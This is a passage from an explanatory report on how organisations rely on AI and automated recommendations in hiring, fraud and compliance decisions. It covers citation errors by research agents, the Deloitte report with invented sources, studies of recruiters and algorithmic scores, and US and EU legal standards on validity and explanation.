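| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining many pages. They varied the limit for only these two models, but the result is a reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of care.

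The exact percentages are uncertain. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, omitted it or left it in doubt, so an unsupported claim could still be true. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been for only some of them. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. Newer models may do better. Still, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

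Dead links are easier to fix than unsupported claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents had probably never existed. These addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, but some may have been real because the archive is incomplete. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1%, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. A vendor can therefore remove the citation errors that readers would notice most easily and still leave unsupported claims in place.

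An expense tool usually cites one company policy instead of the open web, which should make accurate citation easier. But even a perfect citation to the policy can't show whether the guest list is complete.

### Invented sources in a government report

In December 2024, the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising welfare recipients who fail to meet requirements such as looking for work. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist.

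Officials had looked at the footnotes before the report was final. An email of 1 July, in documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), lists twelve formatting problems, nine of them about broken links. The footnotes for the invented works had no links, so a search for broken links could not have exposed them.

A reader who knew the field noticed errors in Deloitte's report that officials had missed. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, came across a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) includes a journalist's list of further errors, among them a second non-existent book attributed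 to Crawford and a non-existent article attributed to another scholar. The journalist later wrote that Deloitte's report also quoted a judge, citing paragraphs that the court order did not contain.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. Its staff had given AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations, and asked them to "complete and format" the citations according to a style guide. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some but not all of the errors. In a later apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

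The employment department also had the footnotes checked one by one. The resulting spreadsheet mostly covers whether each source exists and whether its title, authors, date and link are right. Even on these points the check was uneven, with the same wrong report number accepted in two rows and queried in three others. It can be harder to settle whether a source supports a claim. The report had given the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. In their list, the journalist also objected that the article argued against the kind of system Deloitte had cited it to support, but Deloitte disagreed.

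Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. This is plausible, because the review also drew on computer code, interviews and internal documents. But if the findings hold without the invented sources, those sources were never evidence for them. A reader who trusted the report because of its footnotes had unwarranted trust, as in Jacovi and colleagues' example of trust based on a polished interface.

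Deloitte repaid A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a party press release about a Senate hearing. The government published a corrected report in October 2025, and its official page, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), lists more corrections in February 2026. Western Australia later sought a refund from Deloitte over a different AI-aided report with fake references, according to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026).

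These cases can't show how often AI tools invent sources in compliance work. The Australian review assessed a system, not an individual. But it was public, and specialists had reason to read it, whereas an employee's misconduct file may have only one reader, who may not know the sources it cites.

### Heatmaps and coloured bars in hiring

The best direct evidence on charts in personnel decisions comes from *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024), which reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Each participant played a recruiter at a car company and judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for head of quality management. Half of the applicants did. Some participants worked without advice, and the rest saw recommendations that were right 75% of the time.

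Two of the experiments compared advice from a human colleague with advice from an AI, without any charts. The other three tested visual explanations of AI advice. Two of these used heatmaps, which shade the words in a résumé that the AI treats as important. The third used a bar for each criterion, showing from 0 to 100% how far the applicant met it, with green for 100% and red for anything lower. The human resources employees took part only in an experiment without charts, so the evidence on heatmaps and bars comes from students, some of whom had experience in the field.

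The table shows the share of correct decisions in these three experiments. The last two columns combine participants who saw explanations with those who saw only the recommendation.

| | No advice | AI advice | AI advice with explanation | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, 60 seconds per résumé | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmaps, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
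| Red and green bars | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Adding an explanation to the advice raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points compared with no advice. The human resources employees were no better at resisting it. They made the right decision 68% of the time without advice and 56% when the advice was wrong. In all five experiments, every group with advice did slightly worse than the 75% it would have achieved by always following the recommendation.

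Participants also rated how useful and trustworthy the advice was, from 1 to 7. On average, they rated wrong advice lower than right advice. But in the first experiment, where the paper describes this most fully, people who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as people who followed right advice. With no time limit, heatmaps raised the ratings by half a point or less, but this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' attitudes to AI and other characteristics. The bars raised ratings only for right advice.

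Heatmaps did not significantly change people's confidence in their own decisions. The bars raised it by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong, and hardly changed it when the advice was right. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the bars helped people spot wrong advice and reject it with more confidence. But the bars did not significantly improve accuracy when the advice was wrong, so some of the extra confidence may have come from people who followed the wrong advice.

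Participants faced no consequences for a bad choice, and real recruiters have more freedom in applying criteria. The experiments compared showing a chart with showing none, so they can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the percentages. They also did not test a dashboard, because participants saw one applicant at a time.

### Decimals, colour bands and totals

Some problems with dashboards follow from arithmetic, whatever readers make of them. One is false precision. Suppose a company wants to know whether its files marked 94% really are violations 94% of the time. For a margin of error m, with the usual 95% certainty, the number of past files it needs is about

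n = 1.96² × 0.94 × 0.06 / m²

Justifying a whole-number percentage takes a margin of error of half a percentage point, which requires about 8,700 files with known outcomes. Justifying one decimal place takes a margin of 0.05 points, which requires about 870,000 files. A dashboard that shows "94.3%" therefore implies evidence that few employers could have. The extra digit may still help to order a queue if files with higher scores contain more violations.

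Colour bands have the opposite problem of discarding information. If a dashboard shows files in red from 90%, amber from 60% and green below that, a file at 89% looks the same as one at 60% but different from one at 90%. A file at 59% is green even though it is more likely than not to contain a violation. The boundaries should be based on the costs of errors and review. With the costs used earlier, a person should review every file between 10% and about 99%, which would include many green files and most red ones.

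Totals can mislead even more. In the earlier example of 10,000 expense files, 90 of the 585 flags were right and there were 100 violations in all. A dashboard that reported "585 violations" would overstate the number almost sixfold. "585 files flagged, about 90 likely to be violations" would be accurate, but the company can write that only if it has checked enough flags to know what share are right.

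Charts that compare small groups also need to show uncertainty. Suppose a tool flags 3 of 20 files in one office and 20 of 400 in another. A bar chart would show rates of 15% and 5%, making the first office look three times as bad. But with so few files, the first office's underlying rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 36%, while the second's is probably between 3% and 8%. Drawing these ranges on the chart would show that the offices may not differ. The ranges cover only chance variation, so they would not reveal whether the tool is biased or its flags are often wrong.

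Whether a chart can reveal such a bias also depends on what it counts. In the earlier example of two offices with 50 over-limit dinners each, a chart of the share of those dinners that the tool flagged would show 80% for one office and 20% for the other. A chart of the same flags titled "violations by office" would make the first office look four times as dishonest as the second.

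## Records of organisations that acted on automated recommendations

Records from real employers and government agencies can show what happens when an organisation acts on a system's output for years and people can lose jobs or pay fines as a result, which experiments with invented files and paid volunteers can't. Most of the systems in these records are older than today's language models, so the records are better evidence about how much authority to give a recommendation than about how accurate a current model is.

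### Recommendations checked against later outcomes

Some of the best evidence for relying on a score comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that recruited for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered online questions about technical skills, personality, reasoning and imagined situations at work. A testing company used the answers that had best predicted success in the job to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

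The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it, adjusting for site, month of hire, type of position and local unemployment. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. When the analysis included only workers who had already left, the gain was about 14%. Either gain matters because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first few weeks in paid training.

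Hoffman and colleagues then looked at managers who hired against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone with a lower colour while passing over someone with a higher one, and adjusted for how many exceptions were possible:

exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible with the same applicants and number of hires

Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired over the two remaining greens, which counts as two exceptions. If the manager had hired both yellows, each would have been hired over three greens, giving the maximum of six exceptions. The exception rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. In the real data, the rate averaged 22%.

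Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those who overrode the test more often made hires who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with about 6% less time in the job. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so often should have made better hires. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at sites with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at sites one standard deviation above the average.

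The data didn't include job offers, so they couldn't show whether a manager had hired a yellow applicant only because the greens had turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over at first and hired in a later month. Greens who had waited stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows who had waited stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Greens who had waited stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, there was no evidence that exceptions brought in more productive people.

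This is good evidence that these managers overrode the test too often, though some of their exceptions may have been right. Nobody assigned managers to override more or less, and the firms had chosen to buy the test, presumably because they expected it to help. The job was also simple and solitary, and a manager's own impression may be worth more when the work is complex or depends on a team.

Because managers made exceptions and hired some yellow and red applicants, the researchers could check the test by comparing how long each group stayed. On average, green hires stayed 12 days longer than yellow hires, who stayed 18 days longer than red hires. A firm that automatically rejected every red applicant would have had no red hires to compare.

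Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested whether AI could conduct job interviews, working with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Of 67,056 eligible applications, they randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and the rest to a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results before deciding whether to make an offer.

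Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a difference of 1.03 percentage points. Given the sample sizes, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.6 points. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Of the company's recruiters who were surveyed, 48% had predicted lower retention in the AI group and only 13% had predicted higher retention.

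Among applicants who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. This suggests that the extra offers did not go to unsuitable people, because more of those who accepted should then have dropped out. The increase in offers alone would not show this, since AI interviews could simply have made applicants look better, and recruiters did give higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

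The main comparison also includes everyone assigned to the AI, even the 5% who ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it and the 7% whose calls had technical problems. Leaving them out could make the comparison misleading. In another recruitment experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of invited applicants completed an AI interview, and those who did may have wanted the job more than those who didn't.

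The interview experiment supports using AI to collect information for a human decision, which gives the AI little authority. The agent didn't recommend anyone. The result comes from one provider, one country and one kind of job, as Zhao and Wei point out, and a month is a short time to judge a hire. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study, though the company had no role in the analysis.

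When applicants could choose between an AI and a human, 78% picked the AI, and their average test scores were lower than those of applicants who picked the human. A follow-up described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* found that offering the choice helped firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantaged less experienced ones.

In both studies, the case for relying on the system was based on what workers did after they were hired, not on the system's stated confidence.

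### Scores that people couldn't check or contest

The Houston school district used a statistical model to rate its teachers between 2011 and 2015. Software from a private company, SAS, compared the growth in test scores of each teacher's pupils with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands, "well below".

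The number therefore mixed the size of a shortfall with the uncertainty of the estimate. If two teachers' pupils both fall one point short of the average, but the standard error is 0.4 for one teacher and 0.8 for the other, the teachers score −2.5 and −1.25, and only the first lands in the lowest band. If the errors are normally distributed, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers would also score below −2, in the lowest band, by chance.

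According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers these ratings classed as ineffective, and it made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. Between 20% and 25% of these teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The district said it had never dismissed anyone on the score alone, but the court found evidence to the contrary, including letters that gave poor pupil progress or low scores as the reason for termination.

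Teachers facing dismissal could have a hearing, but they couldn't check how their scores were calculated. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which didn't verify the scores either. The teachers' expert witness had more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant paying to rerun the whole district's analysis, which could have changed everyone else's score. The district argued that teachers had no right to replicate a score to the last decimal place, but a score of −2.01 instead of −1.99 was enough to put a teacher in the lowest band.

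In May 2017 the court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go ahead. It relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have their samples retested. The court rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. One of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

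The two sides settled that October. According to a union statement reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge. Nobody had measured how many scores were wrong, so the ruling is weak evidence against the model's accuracy. But it shows that a score can be informative on average and still be an unfair basis for dismissing someone who can't check it for errors.

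Uber closed the accounts of four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, after its systems flagged possible fraud, and gave them little opportunity to respond. The closures were final, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber said that specialists in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. A lower court had accepted the review as genuine.

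The appeal court reached a different conclusion about one of the four drivers, whom Uber had interviewed before closing the account. BDK Advokati reports that the interview made real human involvement plausible enough for the court. The other three had had no chance to give their side. An interview can bring out facts that a second look at the same data would miss, such as the two clients the employee in the expense example forgot to list.

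The court also ordered Uber to explain the automated part of the decisions, including the factors it used and their relative weight. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that a district court ruled in October 2023 that Uber had not done this for two drivers and had only supplied more information about its human review. The penalty covered 146 days of non-compliance at €4,000 a day. These rulings concerned how Uber made its decisions and what it had to disclose, so they don't show how often its fraud signals were wrong.

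From October 2013 to August 2015, the computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency identified suspected fraud and imposed penalties, in many cases without any staff involvement. It flagged 53,633 cases in roughly that period, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state later reviewed 22,427 of these cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. This rate applies to findings made by the computer, according to the Associated Press (2017).

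Fewer than 7% of those findings were thus correct. That rate might have justified a closer look at each claim, but Michigan treated the findings as proof. People accused of fraud faced penalties, wage deductions and the loss of tax refunds, and the state eventually dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017).

People could appeal, but many didn't get adequate notice of the accusation. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a state audit found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing them. The station had been broadcasting stories for a year about innocent people facing large fines. Reporters, auditors and people who appealed had all raised problems before the state published its 93% figure. The agency stopped fully automated fraud decisions in August 2015, according to the Michigan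 Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Some people accused by Michigan's system never received a letter, and Houston's teachers could not check their scores. A language model might make fewer mistakes than Michigan's system or give a clearer reason for each accusation, but it would not have got letters to those people or let the teachers check their scores.

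### What recruiters do with low scores

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, collected evidence on the use of AI in hiring from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded in its report, *Recruitment rewired*, that many of them were probably making fully automated decisions, although most thought their tools only supported human ones.

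In *Meaningful human involvement*, its chapter on human review, the ICO says it often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants' results or answers. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as automated decisions even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

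The tool therefore has more authority over red candidates than over green ones. Someone reviews its recommendation on a green candidate, but a red rating is in effect the decision. An employer that describes its process by what happens to successful candidates will miss this difference.

Employers with many applicants find it hard to review every application properly. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If a recruiter spent three minutes on each, this would take 500 hours, or about 13 working weeks. Employers buy automated screening tools to save that time, so an employer that keeps a promise to review every applicant properly loses much of the saving.

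The employers volunteered, and the ICO didn't audit them or say how many neglected low scorers. Volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, which would make the problem more common elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

The ICO also didn't study what happened to applicants, so it can't say whether the managers missed good people. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, some employers said their tools had improved retention. That is possible, since the colour-coded test that Hoffman and colleagues studied did improve it, but a firm that hires only applicants rated green can't compare their retention with that of applicants rated red.

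### One CV, several scores

An employer can check whether a tool scores the same application consistently without knowing which candidates would have succeeded. Privacy International, a British campaign group, tested this for *Humanless Resources?* in January and February 2026 on two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It created ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Ten invented candidates with the same CV then applied, one to each advertisement. The group repeated the exercise with CVs written by ChatGPT, and gave the same scripted answers in several of Talenteria's AI video interviews.

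| Identical material | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal officer's CV, Talenteria | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Technologist's CV, Talenteria | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Technologist's CV written by ChatGPT, Manatal | 55% | 78% |
| Legal officer's interview answers, Talenteria | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |

Some of these differences could decide an application. With a cut-off of 6, an employer could reject the legal officer's CV on one attempt and accept it on another. When Privacy International set that cut-off on Talenteria, the platform applied it inconsistently, rejecting two technologists who had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

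Manatal scored the original technologist's CV more consistently, giving it 28% in eight of ten attempts, but that doesn't show the score was right. Both platforms gave higher scores to the ChatGPT CVs, even though one still had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" under education. Privacy International suspects that the platforms were matching keywords, because ChatGPT had written the CVs from the job descriptions. The largest gap it reported, 3.67 points on Talenteria, overstates the typical difference because it compares the highest-scoring ChatGPT CV with the lowest-scoring human one.

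The written reasons didn't explain the scores. Talenteria gave one legal candidate 7 out of 10. Its summary cited a lack of depth in human rights and less than three years of relevant experience, when a higher score required seven years. On Manatal, adding a requirement to know one of six languages raised a candidate's score from 60% to 70%, although the CV didn't list any language skills. English was one of the six, so the system may have counted the language the CV was written in, but the recruiter had no way to tell.

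Talenteria's tool included an automated screening question about programming languages, with Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript as the expected answers. A candidate who listed Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL got one star out of four and the label "No match". The stated reason, that Java and C# were missing, was accurate. Whether that should disqualify the candidate depends on the job, and a recruiter who knew the work could quickly decide. Talenteria replied that employers should use these questions only for strict requirements, such as a licence or the right to work.

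This was a small test of two products on free trials, and it didn't measure whether higher-scoring candidates would do better in a job. Talenteria told Privacy International that it had since moved to a newer model, changed its scoring and allowed recruiters to replace the AI's score with their own, so the exact ranges may be out of date. Manatal didn't reply. Talenteria also said that it releases a new version about once a month, so an employer's own test could go out of date just as quickly.

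### Which failures become known

Court cases are a poor guide to how often automated recommendations fail. Systems that work well give nobody a reason to sue, and people harmed by a failure can sue only if they know a system affected them, have enough at stake, and have the money or a union to support the case. Houston's teachers and Uber's drivers had unions. An applicant whom a recruiter rejects after a glance at a red label may never learn what was on it, so that kind of failure is much less likely to reach a judge.

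Studies of successful systems are selective too. The firms in the hiring-test study had decided to buy the test, and its vendor supplied the data. The recruitment company in the interview experiment had already built an AI interviewer and agreed to let researchers examine it. Companies that tried a tool and dropped it seldom publish the results. Some employers the ICO first contacted had stopped using automated recruitment, but they said only that they no longer had a business need for it.

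Appeals inside an organisation have the same weakness. Suppose a compliance tool leads to 1,000 sanctions, 20 employees appeal and 18 win. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of wrong sanctions could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.8%, because nobody has checked the other 980.

Michigan is unusual because the state checked its automated system's fraud findings. Only 8% of those findings survived appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people have more reason to appeal, so that figure could have overstated the system's error rate. The state then reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed and reversed about 44,000, or roughly 70%, WKAR reports.

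The error rate among appealed cases was probably higher than the overall rate, but most of the people who didn't appeal were also wrongly accused. The published total doesn't separate decisions made by the computer alone from those with some staff involvement, so it can't show how much the staff helped. It does show that wrongly accused people may not complain, especially when they don't receive proper notice. The state was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

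Complete records can also reveal problems that no individual would notice. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of a partly automated public-employment process that used about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The results looked equal between groups overall, but when the auditor broke them down further, differences appeared by salary, by age and for people who belonged to more than one group.

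## What law and professional standards ask for

Rules for personnel and compliance decisions mostly require either evidence that a tool works or reasons the affected person can use. None of the rules below accepts a tool's stated confidence as proof that its recommendation is right.

### Job-related validity

The oldest test comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also forbids requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another, unless they relate to the job. This unequal effect is called disparate impact. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which describe the evidence an employer needs to show that a requirement relates to the job.

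Under the Guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has a disparate impact has to validate it. The usual sign of disparate impact is that one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2000) lists three acceptable kinds of study. A criterion-related study shows that people who score higher on the procedure tend to do better at the work. A content study shows that the procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the procedure measures a trait and that the trait matters in the job.

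A criterion-related study could use a confidence figure only as the score being tested. For example, a firm might take the people it hired and compare the figures its tool gave them with their supervisors' later ratings. The Guidelines generally expect a relationship that is statistically significant at the 5% level, so a correlation of 0.2 would need about 97 hires to qualify. A tool that gave everyone the same figure would fail even if it were well calibrated, because its figures could not correlate with the ratings.

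A rationale counts even less as evidence of validity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No assumption of validity* (2025) excludes promotional literature, sellers' credentials, testimonials and anecdotal accounts as substitutes for such evidence. A vendor's list of satisfied customers therefore can't replace it, and neither could a folder of persuasive explanations for individual rejections. Human review doesn't remove the need for evidence, because professional supervision "is not a substitute for documented evidence of validity".

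Under the Guidelines, the evidence an employer needs also depends on how much weight it gives a score. Evidence that justifies using a test to pass or fail applicants may not justify using it to rank them, if ranking has the greater disparate impact. An employer that switches from using a tool to screen out unqualified people to using it to choose the top ten may need a new study.

Professional standards apply the same reasoning whether or not a tool has a disparate impact. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, treats validity as belonging to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, whose members design hiring tests, recommended in 2023 that AI-based assessments meet the same standards as any other. It also recommended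 that scores predict job performance and stay consistent when someone is reassessed. The platforms that scored the same CV differently across attempts would have trouble meeting the consistency recommendation.

### A federal standard in retreat

The Guidelines are now losing their official status. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the Guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related, and would hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job.

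The federal government's own personnel rules stopped referring to the Guidelines on 31 July, but agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards.

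The statute has not changed. A claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the claimant can win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind courts in interpreting the statute. Former EEOC leaders object that the opinion leans heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

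The two readings would treat a rationale differently. If an employer only has to show a plausible connection between the tool and the job, a sensible-sounding account of what the tool looks for might be nearly enough. Under the Guidelines, the same account would be a hypothesis for a validity study to test. Employment specialists quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep doing these studies.

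### Validating models in banks

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for longer than most, because banks use statistical models to set loan terms and detect money laundering. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current American guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. It replaces the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance.

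Its central check is "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened. A bank could use a model's confidence figures in this analysis, but only by checking them against results. For money laundering, as for expense fraud, results are usually known only for the cases someone investigated.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. A rationale written by the model under review can't provide that independence. Explanations can help validators study the model and check whether its design is sound. The guidance mentions interpretability measures as one option for this, but the bank still needs outcomes analysis.

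The guidance also applies to purchased models, so the bank, or someone it hires, should validate a vendor's product and keep monitoring its results, even if the vendor withholds the code. It warns that an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, and advises further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose.

These principles fit AI recommendations well, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes simple rule-based software. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that writes "94% confident" and three reasons on a customer's file, or a program that only looks for exact name matches. Banks should choose suitable controls for such tools themselves. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The regulators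 plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows some exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but someone who consents can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

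The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a machine produce a score and a person sign the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a lender had then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision.

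In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency, which did know, would have no duty under these rules to explain it.

The test depends on how people use the number, not how accurate it is. An employer that defends relying on a vendor's score by citing its accuracy may also provide evidence that the score was the decision. The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning seems to cover a hiring platform whose low ratings recruiters barely look at before rejecting people. The Amsterdam ruling on Uber's reviews in Kraków also depended on what the human reviewers had actually contributed.

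In a second case, decided in February 2025, the Court explained what an affected person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

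The company might explain the result by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed it. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every computational step isn't enough. If the company considers the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A language model's rationale can leave out the factor that changed its recommendation, so a company can't assume that forwarding the rationale meets the standard. Describing how different data would have changed the result is more demanding, because the company has to run the case again. For the expense file, the company might find that the tool would have cleared the dinner if the guest list had included two clients. The employee could then produce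 the clients' names.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, and monitoring employees' performance or behaviour. An expense tool could count as high-risk if an employer uses it to assess employees' conduct, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention screening customers against sanctions lists.

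| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider (usually the vendor) | Instructions that state the level of accuracy to expect and help users interpret the output |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people override the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on it |
| 15 | Provider | An appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, with the metrics declared in the instructions |
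| 26 | Deployer (here, the employer) | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 15 comes closest to addressing whether recommendations are right, but it sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the choice of metric open. The vendor in the earlier example could declare 95% accuracy even though most of its tool's flags were wrong. A confidence figure on each file may help users interpret the output, which is the aim of Article 13, but it doesn't replace the declared accuracy.

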